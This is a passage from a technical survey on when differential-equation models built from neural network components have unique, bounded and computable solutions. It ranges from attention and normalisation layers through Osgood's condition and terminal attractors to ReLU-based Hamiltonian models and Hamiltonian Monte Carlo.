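This bound grows as R² for long tokens and as √n for long sequences. If the norms and R are all 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400. Masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, has a similar bound with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

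Castin and colleagues also show that some inputs reach √n growth, up to a constant factor, at realistic sequence lengths. They measured the local constant in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constant grew more slowly, at about n^(1/4), though in the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because token sizes were correlated with sequence length. Another bound doesn't depend on n, but it contains e^(2‖A‖R²). They estimate that the exponent exceeds 100 in both models, so this bound has no practical use.

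In an attention equation, the number of tokens is fixed, so growth with n does not threaten existence or uniqueness. Growth with R might, because the tokens move and R could increase. To rule out blow-up, consider

dx_i/dt = V (P_i1 x_1 + … + P_in x_n).

An average can't be longer than the longest token, so each token's speed is at most ‖V‖ times that length. If R(t) is the length of the longest token at time t, then R grows no faster than ‖V‖R, and Grönwall's inequality gives

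R(t) ≤ R(0) e^(‖V‖t).

With ‖V‖ = 2, the longest token can grow at most 7.39-fold in one unit of time. The vector field is also smooth, so by the linear-growth rule every starting sequence has exactly one solution for all time.

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) proves the same result using the exponential bound, and *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) extends it to masked attention with a V that varies in time. Both proofs rely on limited speed to make up for unlimited steepness. The guarantee on sensitivity is much weaker. For two tokens that start within distance 1 of the origin, with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, Castin and colleagues' bound combined with the growth of R allows a small error to grow by a factor of about 20 million in one unit of time.

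The argument also needs the weights to vary continuously. If we multiply every score by a growing factor, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring token, and in the limit the output jumps whenever the highest-scoring token changes. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) studies this limit and notes that the classical theorems no longer apply, but it still proves existence and uniqueness under conditions on where the tokens start.

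### Normalisation layers

Almost every transformer rescales its tokens between layers. *LayerNorm* subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. *RMSNorm* divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

LayerNorm isn't continuous as written. With γ = 1 and β = 0, it maps the token (s, −s) to (1, −1) for every positive s and to (−1, 1) for every negative s. At s = 0, it divides zero by zero. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) concludes that the raw operation is not Lipschitz.

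Programmers avoid the division by zero by adding a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, so the first entry becomes s/√(s² + ε). *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) states that practical implementations always contain such a constant, and that it makes both LayerNorm and RMSNorm globally Lipschitz. For LayerNorm, *Power law graph attention* (2026) gives the bound

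L ≤ (largest |γ|) / √(v + ε)

on tokens whose variance is at least v. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the value used there, the constant is about 1 for tokens of variance 1 or more, but 1,000 if the variance can be zero.

A Lipschitz constant of 1,000 guarantees uniqueness, but solutions that start close together can still separate quickly. The right-hand side of dz/dt = z/√(z² + 10⁻⁶) has this constant, so the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. The solution that starts at 0 stays there, while the one that starts at 10⁻⁹ is at about 0.99 by t = 1.

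BatchNorm, an older design common in image networks, uses the mean and variance of a whole batch of examples during training, so each example's output depends on the others in the batch. A single example then has no vector field of its own, and the theorem has to be applied to the batch as one large state. After training, BatchNorm uses stored values, and *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* notes that it is then a fixed scaling and shift.

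Normalisation can also give a global Lipschitz constant to a layer that lacks one, because it limits the size of the layer's input. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves this for layers whose slope at z is at most L1|z| + L0, such as squared ReLU and SwiGLU. If the normalisation layer in front never increases distances and never outputs a vector longer than M, the combined layer has a global Lipschitz constant of at most L1·M + L0.

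The function N(z) = z/√(1 + z²) has slope at most 1 and absolute value below 1, so ReLU(N(z))² has Lipschitz constant at most 2. The solution of dz/dt = ReLU(N(z))² with z(0) = 1 satisfies z − 1/z = t, which gives z(1) ≈ 1.618. Without N, the equation becomes dz/dt = ReLU(z)², and its solution from the same starting point blows up at t = 1.

Normalisation helps attention in the same way. Castin and colleagues point out that it confines attention's inputs to a ball whose size depends only on the layer's learned parameters. With ε in the denominator, normalised attention is therefore globally Lipschitz, and its speed has a fixed upper limit B. Such a limit rules out blow-up even without a global Lipschitz constant. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) proves this special case of the linear-growth rule in a short lemma.

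### Vector fields with bounded solutions by design

Some designers choose the form of the equation so that no solution can leave a bounded region. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, gave each neuron's state x the equation

dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x),

where τ > 0 and A are learned constants and f is a network that receives the states of all the neurons and an outside input. The name refers to the neuron's response time, τ/(1 + τf), which varies with f. The product of f and x has no global Lipschitz constant once there are two neurons. If f for the first neuron is a sigmoid of x2, for instance, the slope in the x2 direction is proportional to A − x1. Since f stays between 0 and 1, however, growth is at most linear and solutions are unique for all time.

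Hasani and colleagues also prove that x stays between the smaller and the larger of 0 and A. If x is above both, then −x/τ is negative and f·(A − x) is negative or zero, so x falls. If x is below both, it rises. This holds however large the outside input becomes, but it depends on f being non-negative, as a sigmoid is. They also ran networks with tanh in f, which can make f negative, so the argument fails. If f stays at −1 and τ = 2, the equation becomes dx/dt = x/2 − A, and solutions that start above 2A grow exponentially. Bounded solutions can still be hard to compute. Hasani and colleagues found these equations stiff, so they built a special solver.

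For polynomial vector fields, boundedness depends on the signs of the terms as well as their size, as −z³ and z³ show. Alcalde and Fantuzzi (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Polynomial ODEs with Provably Bounded Solutions*, present a method called SILAS that fits a polynomial equation to measurements together with a proof that its solutions are bounded. The proof is a *Lyapunov function*, a function v of the state that grows without limit as the state moves away in any direction. It must satisfy

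b − v(z) − α·(the rate of change of v along the solution through z) ≥ 0

at every state z, for some constants b ≥ 0 and α > 0. Whenever v is above b, it must then be falling, and Grönwall's inequality gives

v(z(t)) ≤ b + (v(z0) − b) e^(−t/α).

For dz/dt = z − z³, the function v = z² changes at the rate 2z² − 2z⁴. With b = 1 and α = 1/2, the left-hand side of the condition is 1 − 2z² + z⁴ = (z² − 1)², which is never negative. Every solution therefore approaches the interval from −1 to 1 or stays inside it.

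Checking that a general polynomial is never negative is NP-hard. SILAS instead requires the expression to be a sum of squares, as it is here, which is a stronger condition that standard optimisation software can handle. It first estimates a Lyapunov function v from the data, then alternates between fitting the vector field with v fixed and improving v with the field fixed. A zero vector field always satisfies the constraints, so each step has a solution and the method always returns an equation whose solutions stay bounded. In one dimension, the condition excludes every polynomial whose highest power is even, including z².

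Alcalde and Fantuzzi tested SILAS on 109 chaotic systems from a standard library, using polynomials of degree 2 to 7. They simulated one trajectory of each system, fitted the equation to the first half, and compared the learned vector field with the true one along the trajectory. The mean error was below 1% for 71 of the 82 systems with polynomial equations, but for only 10 of the other 27. The method did badly on one system with a jump and on two with sharp tanh transitions, which a polynomial of degree 7 can't follow closely. More data sometimes helped. For one system, five times as many measurements cut the error from 7% to 0.07%. Alcalde and Fantuzzi also reduced a simulated chemical reaction with diffusion to equations in three, four or five variables, and these reproduced its irregular bursts in a test lasting 100 time units.

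The guarantee covers the fitted equation but not the system that produced the data. One of the 109 systems, SprottA, has a bounded chaotic attractor but blows up from some other starting states. SILAS matched SprottA's vector field to within 1% along the attractor, but the fitted equation incorrectly gives bounded solutions from the starting states where the real system blows up.

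## Continuous vector fields with more than one solution

*Peano's theorem* guarantees at least one solution, for at least a short time, wherever f is continuous in z and t. Giuseppe Peano published it in 1886 with a faulty proof and gave a correct one in 1890.

One proof that a solution exists runs Euler's method with smaller and smaller steps. Near the start the speed stays below some bound M, so none of the resulting paths is steeper than M, and by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem some sequence of them converges. The limit satisfies the integral equation, so it is a solution, but different sequences may converge to different solutions. Brattka and Smischliaew (2024), in *Computability of Initial Value Problems*, describe another proof, which keeps the integral equation of Picard's method but replaces Banach's fixed-point theorem with Schauder's. Schauder's theorem guarantees that some path satisfies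 the equation but does not provide an iteration that finds it.

### The square-root equation

The standard example is

dz/dt = √z, z(0) = 0.

The constant path z = 0 is a solution, because √0 = 0. So is z = t²/4, which grows at the rate t/2, its own square root. The state can also wait at 0 until any time t0 and then leave:

z(t) = 0 up to t0, and z(t) = (t − t0)²/4 afterwards.

At t = 2 the state can therefore be any number from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the state leaves 0 immediately, 0.25 if it leaves at t = 1, and 0 if it has not left yet.

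For dz/dt = √|z| with z(0) = 0, the limit of Picard iteration depends on the first guess. If the first guess is z = 0, every later guess is also 0. If the first guess is z = t, the successive guesses at t = 1 are 1, 0.667, 0.467 and 0.364, and they converge to 0.25, the value at t = 1 of a second solution, z = t²/4.

In *Designer Non-uniqueness*, the mathematician Nick Trefethen explains non-uniqueness by plotting every solution as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the state on the vertical axis. The curves never touch where solutions are unique, but they meet at any starting point that has several solutions. For the square-root equation, all the parabolas (t − t0)²/4 touch the line z = 0.

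We can also use the picture to build such equations, by drawing a family of curves with pinches at chosen points and defining f at each point as the slope of the curves there. Adding pinches at ever smaller scales gives, in the limit, a continuous f for which every starting point has more than one solution, however short the time span. Mikhail Lavrentiev published the first example in 1925, and Philip Hartman published another in 1963.

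### What a solver returns

A solver given the square-root equation returns one solution without warning that others exist. Euler's method, started at exactly 0, computes a velocity of 0 and stays there for any step size. Heun's method also stays at 0, because its trial step ends at 0, where the velocity is again 0. An adaptive solver estimates its error by comparing two approximations, and since both are 0, its estimated error is 0.

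From a start z0 above 0, the unique solution is (√z0 + t/2)². Starting at 10⁻¹² gives 1.000002 at t = 2. Euler's method gives about 0.949 with 200 steps and 0.994 with 2,000, converging to the exact value as the number of steps grows. Starting at 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, also leads to about 1.

The answer therefore depends on rounding error. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, so a program that computes its starting state this way ends near 1. If the program computes 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1, it gets −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which has no real square root, and the calculation fails.

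The computed solution also depends on the numerical method. Implicit Euler uses the velocity at the end of each step instead of the start, so its first step must satisfy z1 = h√z1, which has the solutions z1 = 0 and z1 = h². The routine that solves this equation returns one or the other depending on its initial guess, and the solver then either stays at 0 or approximates t²/4.

Gradients also fail, because the derivative of z(2) with respect to the starting state is 1 + 1/√z0, which is about a million at z0 = 10⁻¹² and infinite at 0. The solutions of a network built from tanh or ReLU can't branch in this way, but the network can come close enough to cause much the same practical problems.

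### Osgood's condition

The Lipschitz condition isn't the weakest one that prevents branching. William Osgood found a weaker one in 1898. Suppose that two states a distance r apart never differ in velocity by more than ω(r), where ω is a continuous, increasing function with ω(0) = 0. The Lipschitz condition is the case ω(r) = Lr. A gap between two solutions then takes at least

∫ dr/ω(r), from δ to ε,

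to grow from δ to ε. *Osgood's condition* is that this integral goes to infinity as δ goes to 0. Two solutions from the same start would then need an infinite time to become any distance apart, so they never separate.

For ω(r) = Lr the integral is ln(ε/δ)/L, which has no upper limit as δ shrinks. For ω(r) = √r it is 2√ε − 2√δ, which never exceeds 2√ε, so a gap can open from nothing to 0.1 in a time of 0.63. Between the two lies ω(r) = r ln(1/r), whose slope is infinite at 0 but whose integral still diverges, though extremely slowly. The table compares three equations, each at t = 2:

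| Equation | From 0 | From 10⁻³⁰⁰ | From 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| dz/dt = z | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| dz/dt = z ln(1/z) | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.024 |
| dz/dt = √z | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the solution is unique and depends continuously on its initial value, as Hadamard's third condition requires, but a solver started 10⁻¹² away from 0 ends at 0.024. Terms of the form p ln p, which are common in machine learning because they appear in entropy, satisfy Osgood's condition but not the Lipschitz condition.

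*Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (Bournez and Núñez, 2026) describes Osgood's condition as the minimal requirement that guarantees uniqueness. This is true among conditions that limit only how much the velocities at two points can differ, given the distance between them. If the integral of 1/ω near 0 is finite, dz/dt = ω(z) has more than one solution starting at 0. A particular field can violate the condition and still have unique solutions, as 1 + √|z| does.

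### The one-sided Lipschitz condition

The Lipschitz condition limits velocity differences in every direction, but only differences that push two states apart can cause branching forwards in time. The *one-sided Lipschitz condition* limits just those:

(z1 − z2) · (f(z1, t) − f(z2, t)) ≤ L |z1 − z2|².

The dot product on the left is half the rate at which the squared distance between two solutions changes. By Grönwall's inequality, the distance therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) over time t. For a function of one variable, L is the largest slope, counting downward slopes as negative, so steep downward slopes do not increase L. The field −z³ meets the condition with L = 0 even though it has no global Lipschitz constant. For a continuous field, the condition also rules out blow-up forwards in time.

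The equation for the water level in a leaky bucket, in suitable units, is

dy/dt = −√y.

The water level y in a leaking bucket follows y′ = −√y, a scaled form of Torricelli's law of 1643. The right-hand side falls as y rises, so the one-sided Lipschitz condition holds with L = 0, and the levels in two buckets never get further apart. Each starting level therefore has exactly one solution forward in time. A bucket filled to 1 follows (1 − t/2)² until it empties at t = 2, and a bucket filled to 4 empties at t = 4. However, a bucket that is empty at t = 5 could have started at any level from 0 to 6.25. Trefethen uses the bucket to explain the square-root equation y′ = √y, which is the same equation with time reversed.

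For a neural ODE, this would break the memory-saving training method of 2018. Suppose that a model follows the bucket equation from y = 1 until t = 3, when the state is exactly 0. The backward solver starts at 0 and stays there, so it reconstructs a bucket that was always empty and computes gradients for the wrong trajectory. A model that satisfies only the one-sided condition has to store its states during the forward solve.

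### Neural networks designed to break the condition

Some researchers have wanted two solutions to merge, so that a network that computes by settling into a resting state reaches it in finite time. If the vector field is Lipschitz with constant L, the speed near the resting state is at most L times the remaining distance, so the distance shrinks no faster than e^(−Lt) and never reaches 0. To arrive in finite time, the field must violate the Lipschitz condition at the resting state.

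In 1988 Michail Zak, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed doing so in networks that recall stored memories. He called such a resting state a *terminal attractor*. A simple example is

dz/dt = −z^(1/3).

Under dz/dt = −z^(1/3), the quantity z^(2/3) falls at the constant rate 2/3, so a state that starts at 1 reaches 0 at t = 1.5 and stays there. Under dz/dt = −z, the same state would still be at about 0.22 at t = 1.5.

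Zak's *Introduction to Terminal Dynamics* also studies the reverse case, the *terminal repeller*. In dz/dt = z^(1/3), a state at 0 can leave upwards or downwards, and Zak treats the two branches as equally probable. If the field alternately attracts and repels, the state follows a random walk, which Zak links to an equation for how probability spreads. The equal probabilities are an assumption added to the differential equation, which also allows the state to stay at 0 for any length of time. On a computer, the direction depends on rounding error.

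Others applied terminal attractors to training. Ordinary gradient descent slows down as the error E approaches 0. A typical terminal-attractor rule rescales the gradient so that

dE/dt = −√E,

which is the bucket equation again. An error of 4 then falls to 0 in a time of 4, whatever the network. The rule achieves this by moving the weights at speed √E/|∇E|, where ∇E is the gradient. At a local minimum, the gradient is 0 while E is not, so this speed becomes infinite.

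Bianchini, Gori and Maggini (1994), in *Does Terminal Attractor Guarantee Global Convergence?*, proved that terminal attractor methods are guaranteed to reach the global minimum only if training begins in its basin of attraction. In the basin of a local minimum, the weights make nearly random jumps, which can turn into cycles, and close to the minimum numerical overflow can stop training. *Terminal attractor algorithms* (Bianchini et al., 1997) reports that if the error function has no local minima, these methods reach the optimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the function.

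Finite-time arrival is also hard to compute accurately. For dz/dt = −z^(1/3), Euler's method with step h overshoots 0 and eventually alternates between +(h/2)^(3/2) and −(h/2)^(3/2). With h = 0.1 these values are ±0.011, and getting within 10⁻⁶ of 0 takes a step of about 0.0002. For dz/dt = −z, Euler's method with a step of 0.1 gets arbitrarily close to 0 if run for long enough. Jones and Tsang (1993), in *On the convergence of feedforward neural networks incoporating terminal attractors*, found the same difficulty in training. The trajectory to the minimum was short in theory, but following it often required higher numerical accuracy and smaller steps. Ordinary gradient descent with a varying learning rate gave comparable gains with less computation.

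The idea has fared better in analogue circuits that solve optimisation problems in real time, where there is no step size. Forti, Grazzini and colleagues, in *A Result on Global Convergence in Finite Time for Nonsmooth Neural Networks*, a 2006 paper, studied networks of the form

dx/dt = Bx + T g(x) + I,

where B makes each neuron decay, T holds the connections, I is a constant input and g is the activation. They allowed activations that behave near the resting state like a power |x|^α with α between 0 and 1, with the sign of x. Under a stability condition on T, every solution reaches the same resting state in finite time, and the proof gives an upper limit on that time. With one neuron and dx/dt = −x − √x, the state goes from 1 to 0 in a time of 2 ln 2, or 1.39.

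A drawback of reaching the resting state in finite time is that the infinitely steep point of each continuous activation must coincide with that state, whose position depends on the input I. Because arrival takes finite time, different starting states also merge, so the starting state cannot be recovered from the final one.

### Computing a solution when it is unique

Uniqueness also affects whether a computer can find a solution at all. In computability theory, a number is *computable* if some program can approximate it to any accuracy requested. An equation is computable if a program can approximate the value of f in the same way, given accurate enough values of the state and time. Keijo Ruohonen proved in 1996 that if a computable equation in any number of dimensions has exactly one solution on a time span, that solution is computable.

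In *Effective Computability of Solutions of Differential Inclusions*, Collins and Graça also show that a solution can be computed if it is unique, using a "ten thousand monkeys" approach. Their program generates every possible chain of small boxes and checks each one. A chain passes if its first boxes contain the starting state and if any state in one set of boxes, moving at any velocity that f takes nearby, must arrive in the next set. Every solution lies inside every chain that passes, so if there were two solutions, no passing chain could be thinner than the gap between them. When the solution is unique, thinner and thinner chains eventually pass, and the program stops when it finds one narrow enough for the required accuracy. The method doesn't require f to be Lipschitz, but there is no limit on how long the search can take.

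When solutions are not unique, there may be no computable solution. *The failure in computable analysis of a classical existence theorem* (Aberth, 1971) gave the first example, a continuous computable f for which no program can compute any solution from z(0) = 0. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009), Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1979 that this can happen even when a program can evaluate f quickly.

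In rough outline, constructions of this kind extend the square root to negative states with the opposite sign, so that a state at 0 can go up or down. The slightest upward push at 0 sends the state to a fixed height, and the slightest downward push sends it to a fixed depth. Every computer program gets its own time slot, and the slots get shorter so that infinitely many fit. In each slot, the field pushes the state up if the program eventually outputs 1 and down if it outputs 0, and the push is smaller the longer the program runs. At the end of the slot, the field reverses, which returns the state to 0 in finite time as a terminal attractor does.

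This f is computable, because a program that is still running after a long time can add only a tiny push. But anyone who could compute a solution could also compute a label, up or down, for every program, and the label would be correct whenever the program outputs 1 or 0. No computer can do that, because a program could look up its own label and output the opposite, which would make the label wrong.

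Brattka and Smischliaew show that if a computable initial value problem has only finitely many solutions, each extended as far as possible, then all of them are computable. A problem with infinitely many solutions can also have computable ones. For example, every solution of the square-root equation that stays at zero until a computable time t0 is computable.

Even when f is very smooth and the solution is unique, Bournez and Campagnolo note that the time at which the solution ends may not be computable. A program can confirm that the solution lasts past a given time, but there may be no program that confirms blow-up. The positive result also covers only ordinary differential equations, while models of circuits and mechanical systems often add algebraic constraints, such as Kirchhoff's laws. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable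 Solutions* (Boche, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system of this kind can have computable inputs and a unique solution whose value is uncomputable even at some computable times. A small example suggests how constraints can cause this. If they require x1 to equal the input u, and x2 is the rate of change of x1, then x2 is the derivative of u, which can be uncomputable even when u is computable.

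### How difficulty grows as fields get rougher

Bournez and Núñez use *reverse mathematics*, which ranks equations by the logical axioms needed to prove that solutions exist. Stephen Simpson had shown that axioms corresponding to ordinary computation are enough for Lipschitz fields. For fields that are merely continuous, he showed that Peano's theorem is equivalent to *weak Kőnig's lemma*, the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each point contains an infinite path. A computer may be unable to find such a path. For some discontinuous fields, Bournez and Núñez use much stronger axioms that allow infinitely many stages of calculation, one after another. Bournez and Gozzi (2024), in *Solvable Initial Value Problems Ruled by Discontinuous Ordinary Differential Equations*, give a discontinuous example whose unique solution encodes which computer programs eventually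 stop.

Two placements in the ranking look less secure. Bournez and Núñez put Osgood's condition level with Peano's theorem, but their argument that it needs such strong axioms relies on a result about all continuous fields, many of which violate the condition. They also use stronger axioms to prove that a solution can be extended as far as possible, although by Brattka and Smischliaew's measure, finding such a solution is no harder than finding a short one.

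Neural networks with tanh or ReLU activations belong to the Lipschitz level, where a solution is always computable but may take a long time to compute. Solving Lipschitz equations to a given number of digits is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Bournez and Núñez note that this holds even for infinitely smooth fields. For polynomial fields, the computation time depends on the length of the solution curve.

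### Random rough fields

These worst cases are carefully built, which leaves open how often branching happens in a typical rough field. Mathematicians measure roughness with the *Hölder exponent* α, for which

|f(z1) − f(z2)| ≤ C |z1 − z2|^α

for some constant C. A Lipschitz field has α = 1, and √z has α = 1/2. For every α below 1, the field |z|^α branches at 0.

In *Effective Lagrangian regularity and the uniqueness threshold for random Hölder velocity fields*, Colombo, Hess-Childs and Rowan (2026) studied random fields that don't change in time. Each field is a sum of independent parts, one for each of the length scales 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The part at scale 2^(−j) has a typical speed of 2^(−αj), and its values at points more than 2^(−j) apart are independent. If α is above 1/2, then with probability 1 every solution is unique until it reaches a point where the field is zero. For α below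 1/2, they constructed examples in four or more dimensions where a positive fraction of starting states have several solutions, even though the field is never zero.

A short calculation in the paper explains the threshold. Take two particles about 2^(−j) apart, carried along by the large-scale parts of the field at a speed of about 1. In a time t, each crosses about 2^j t independent patches of the part at scale 2^(−j), and each patch displaces it by about 2^(−(1+α)j). If the displacements all had the same direction, they would add up to 2^(−αj) t, and the gap would double in a time of 2^(−(1−α)j). These times shrink so fast as j grows that their sum over all scales is finite for any α below 1, so a gap could open from nothing. But the displacements are random and partly cancel, so the total grows only as the square root of the number of patches. The doubling time is then

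2^((2α−1)j).

For α = 0.4, the doubling time is 2^(−0.2j). These times sum to about 7.7 over all scales, so two solutions from the same start can be about 1 apart after a finite time. For α above 1/2, the doubling times no longer shrink, and particles that start at the same point stay together. This calculation is a heuristic, and it overstates the stability above 1/2, where nearby particles can still separate exponentially.

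Cancellation also gives a tighter bound on the distance between two solutions with the same starting point when α is below the threshold. For α = 0.4, the general bound grows as t^(1.67), while Colombo and colleagues prove a bound that grows almost as slowly as t³ for small t, provided the field isn't zero at the starting point.

The exception for zeros matters because the displacements cancel only if the current carries a particle across many patches. There is no current at a zero of the field, and the researchers expect branching there for every α below 1. The square-root equation branches at a zero, and adding 1 to its right-hand side removes both the zero and the branching. In a model designed to settle into resting states, solutions end up at the zeros, where the theorem gives the least protection. The theorem also assumes independence between scales and between distant places, which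 training doesn't enforce.

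## Kinks and jumps in learned vector fields

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope jumps at the kinks where the linear pieces meet. If the network's output is the velocity, solutions exist and are unique despite the kinks, because the network is still Lipschitz.

Many models instead use a network to compute a single number, an energy E(z), and obtain the velocity by differentiating it. An *energy-based* model moves downhill,

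dz/dt = −∇E(z),

where the gradient ∇E lists the slope of E in each coordinate. A *Hamiltonian* model describes mechanics without friction, using positions q, momenta p and a learned total energy H(q, p):

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

When the energy E or Hamiltonian H is smooth, solutions of an energy-based model never gain energy and solutions of a Hamiltonian model keep it constant, which is why designers choose these forms. But if E or H is a ReLU network, the velocity is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the kinks. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires a Lipschitz velocity and Peano's theorem requires a continuous one, so neither applies.

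### One network with two signs

The smallest example is

E(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z),

which equals |z|. Its slope is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, so the downhill equation is dz/dt = −sign(z). A state that starts at 1 moves left at speed 1, reaches 0 at t = 1 and stops there. Now flip the sign of both output weights, so that E(z) = −|z| and

dz/dt = sign(z).

A state at 0 can now move up or down immediately, or wait until any time t0 and then leave in either direction, so at t = 1 it can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Every other starting state has one solution, but the flow map jumps at 0. States starting at 10⁻⁹ and −10⁻⁹ reach about 1 and −1, respectively, at t = 1.

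Whether a state moving downhill on the energy |z| stops at 0 depends on the velocity at exactly 0, where ReLU has no slope. Most software sets that slope to 0. If the energy is written as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), its computed gradient at 0 is then 0, and a state can rest there. If it is written as ReLU(2z) − z, which also equals |z|, the computed gradient at 0 is −1, so the downhill velocity there is +1. A state at 0 then can't stay, because its velocity isn't 0. It can't rise, because the velocity above 0 is −1, and it can't fall, because the velocity below 0 is +1. With the second formula, the equation therefore has no solution starting from 0.

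### Filippov solutions

The Soviet mathematician Aleksei Filippov removed this dependence on a single value by replacing f(z) with a set of velocities F(z). To build F(z), he took all the velocities that f has at states near z, ignoring any set of states with zero volume, added every average of these velocities, and then shrank the neighbourhood down to z. F(z) contains only f(z) where f is continuous, and a range of velocities at a jump. A *Filippov solution* is a continuous path whose velocity belongs to F(z) at almost every moment.

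For both sign equations, F(0) is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains 0, so resting at 0 is a Filippov solution whatever value the software uses for sign(0). For dz/dt = −sign(z), the right-hand side never increases with z, so the one-sided Lipschitz condition holds with L = 0 and resting at 0 is the only solution that starts there. As with the leaky bucket, uniqueness holds only forwards in time, because a state at 0 at t = 5 could have started anywhere from −5 to 5 at t = 0. For dz/dt = sign(z), all the solutions listed above are also Filippov solutions.

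In a network with one hidden layer, E(z) is a sum of terms a·ReLU(w·z + b), each with a kink that is a valley if a is positive and a ridge if a is negative. If every a is positive, E is convex and the downhill equation has exactly one solution forward in time from every starting state. Ordinary training doesn't restrict the signs, so a trained energy can have ridges, and the equation may have several solutions from a state exactly on a ridge.

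In more than one dimension, a solution can also move along a jump. Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems*, describe the possibilities for a field that jumps across a plane:

| Velocities on the two sides | Solution from a state on the plane | Unique forwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Both point through the plane in the same direction | Crosses | Yes |
| Both point towards the plane | Slides along it | Yes |
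| Both point away from the plane | Can leave on either side at any time | No |

To find the sliding velocity, let f⁺ and f⁻ be the velocities on the two sides and ν⁺ and ν⁻ their components perpendicular to the plane. The solution moves with the average αf⁺ + (1 − α)f⁻, where

α = ν⁻/(ν⁻ − ν⁺),

because this is the only average that has no perpendicular component. An example from the paper is dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q + sign(1 − p), which jumps at p = 1. At q = 0.5, the perpendicular velocity is −1.5 just above the line and 0.5 just below it, so α = 0.25 and the state moves along the line at dq/dt = 1. It keeps sliding until q = 1, where the velocity below the line stops pointing towards it, and then drops away.

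Hamiltonian fields behave better at kinks than energy-based ones. Where a continuous H has a kink, its gradient jumps only in the direction perpendicular to the kink. Hamilton's equations rotate the gradient by 90 degrees, so the velocity jumps only parallel to the kink. A trajectory that meets a kink at an angle therefore crosses it in only one way, at least where no other kink meets it. Uniqueness can fail if the trajectory runs along a kink. With H = |p|, the equations are dq/dt = sign(p) and dp/dt = 0, and if the state starts at q = 0, p = 0, then q can be anywhere from −t to t at time t.

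### Evidence from Hamiltonian models

In these examples, only a few starting states have more than one solution, and a randomly chosen start has zero probability of being one of them. The practical evidence against ReLU energies concerns training and accuracy, not uniqueness.

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Hamiltonian Graph Networks with ODE Integrators*, trained a network to output the total energy of four to nine particles joined by springs, and obtained the motion from Hamilton's equations. They report that ReLU did not work well, and used softplus instead. They hypothesize that ReLU networks are hard to train here because their derivatives are piecewise constant, which gradient-based training struggles to adjust. For example, a·ReLU(wz + b) has slope aw where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. Changing b moves the jump between these slopes, but the derivative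 of the slope with respect to b is 0 wherever it exists, so the gradient does not indicate where the jump should be. They also note that the earlier *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* worked better with tanh than with ReLU.

Softplus avoids both problems because its derivative, the sigmoid, is bounded and Lipschitz. The gradient of a softplus network is built from weight matrices and sigmoids whose inputs are Lipschitz in z, so the gradient is globally Lipschitz and every initial condition has exactly one solution.

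*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* gives a more precise account of the damage. It uses the same equations to draw random samples from a probability distribution, such as the distribution over a network's weights given some data. In that case, the weights are the position q, and the potential energy U(q) is minus the logarithm of their probability. The sampler draws a random momentum p at the start of each run, and the total energy is H = U(q) + |p|²/2. The leapfrog solver then follows the trajectory by changing p for half a step, q for a full step and p for another half step. The sampler always accepts the end point if the total energy has not risen. If it has risen by ΔH, the sampler accepts with probability e^(−ΔH) and otherwise stays where it was. An exact solution would keep H constant, so the sampler would accept every proposal.

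For a ReLU network, U has a kink wherever a small change in the weights switches a neuron on or off for some data point. Since the kinks occupy zero volume, it is natural to assume that they don't matter. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, show that this is half right. The sampler still draws from the correct distribution, but a leapfrog step of length ε that crosses a kink changes the energy by about

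ΔH ≈ (ε/2 − ε1) p · (the jump in ∇U),

where ε1 is the time from the start of the step to the crossing. The error is proportional to ε, unless the crossing happens to fall in the middle of the step. For a smooth U it is proportional to ε³.

Take U(q) = |q|, with q = −0.02 and p = 1. A leapfrog step of length 0.1 ends at q = 0.085 and p = 1, so the energy rises from 0.52 to 0.585. With a step of 0.01 and a start at −0.002, so that the crossing falls at about the same fraction of the step, the energy rises by 0.006. Shortening the step tenfold makes the error only about ten times smaller, whereas with a smooth U it would be a thousand times smaller. Over a run of fixed length with step length ε, the error is of order ε instead of ε². Choosing another value for the slope of ReLU at 0 can't help, because the error comes from the difference between the slopes of U on the two sides of 0.

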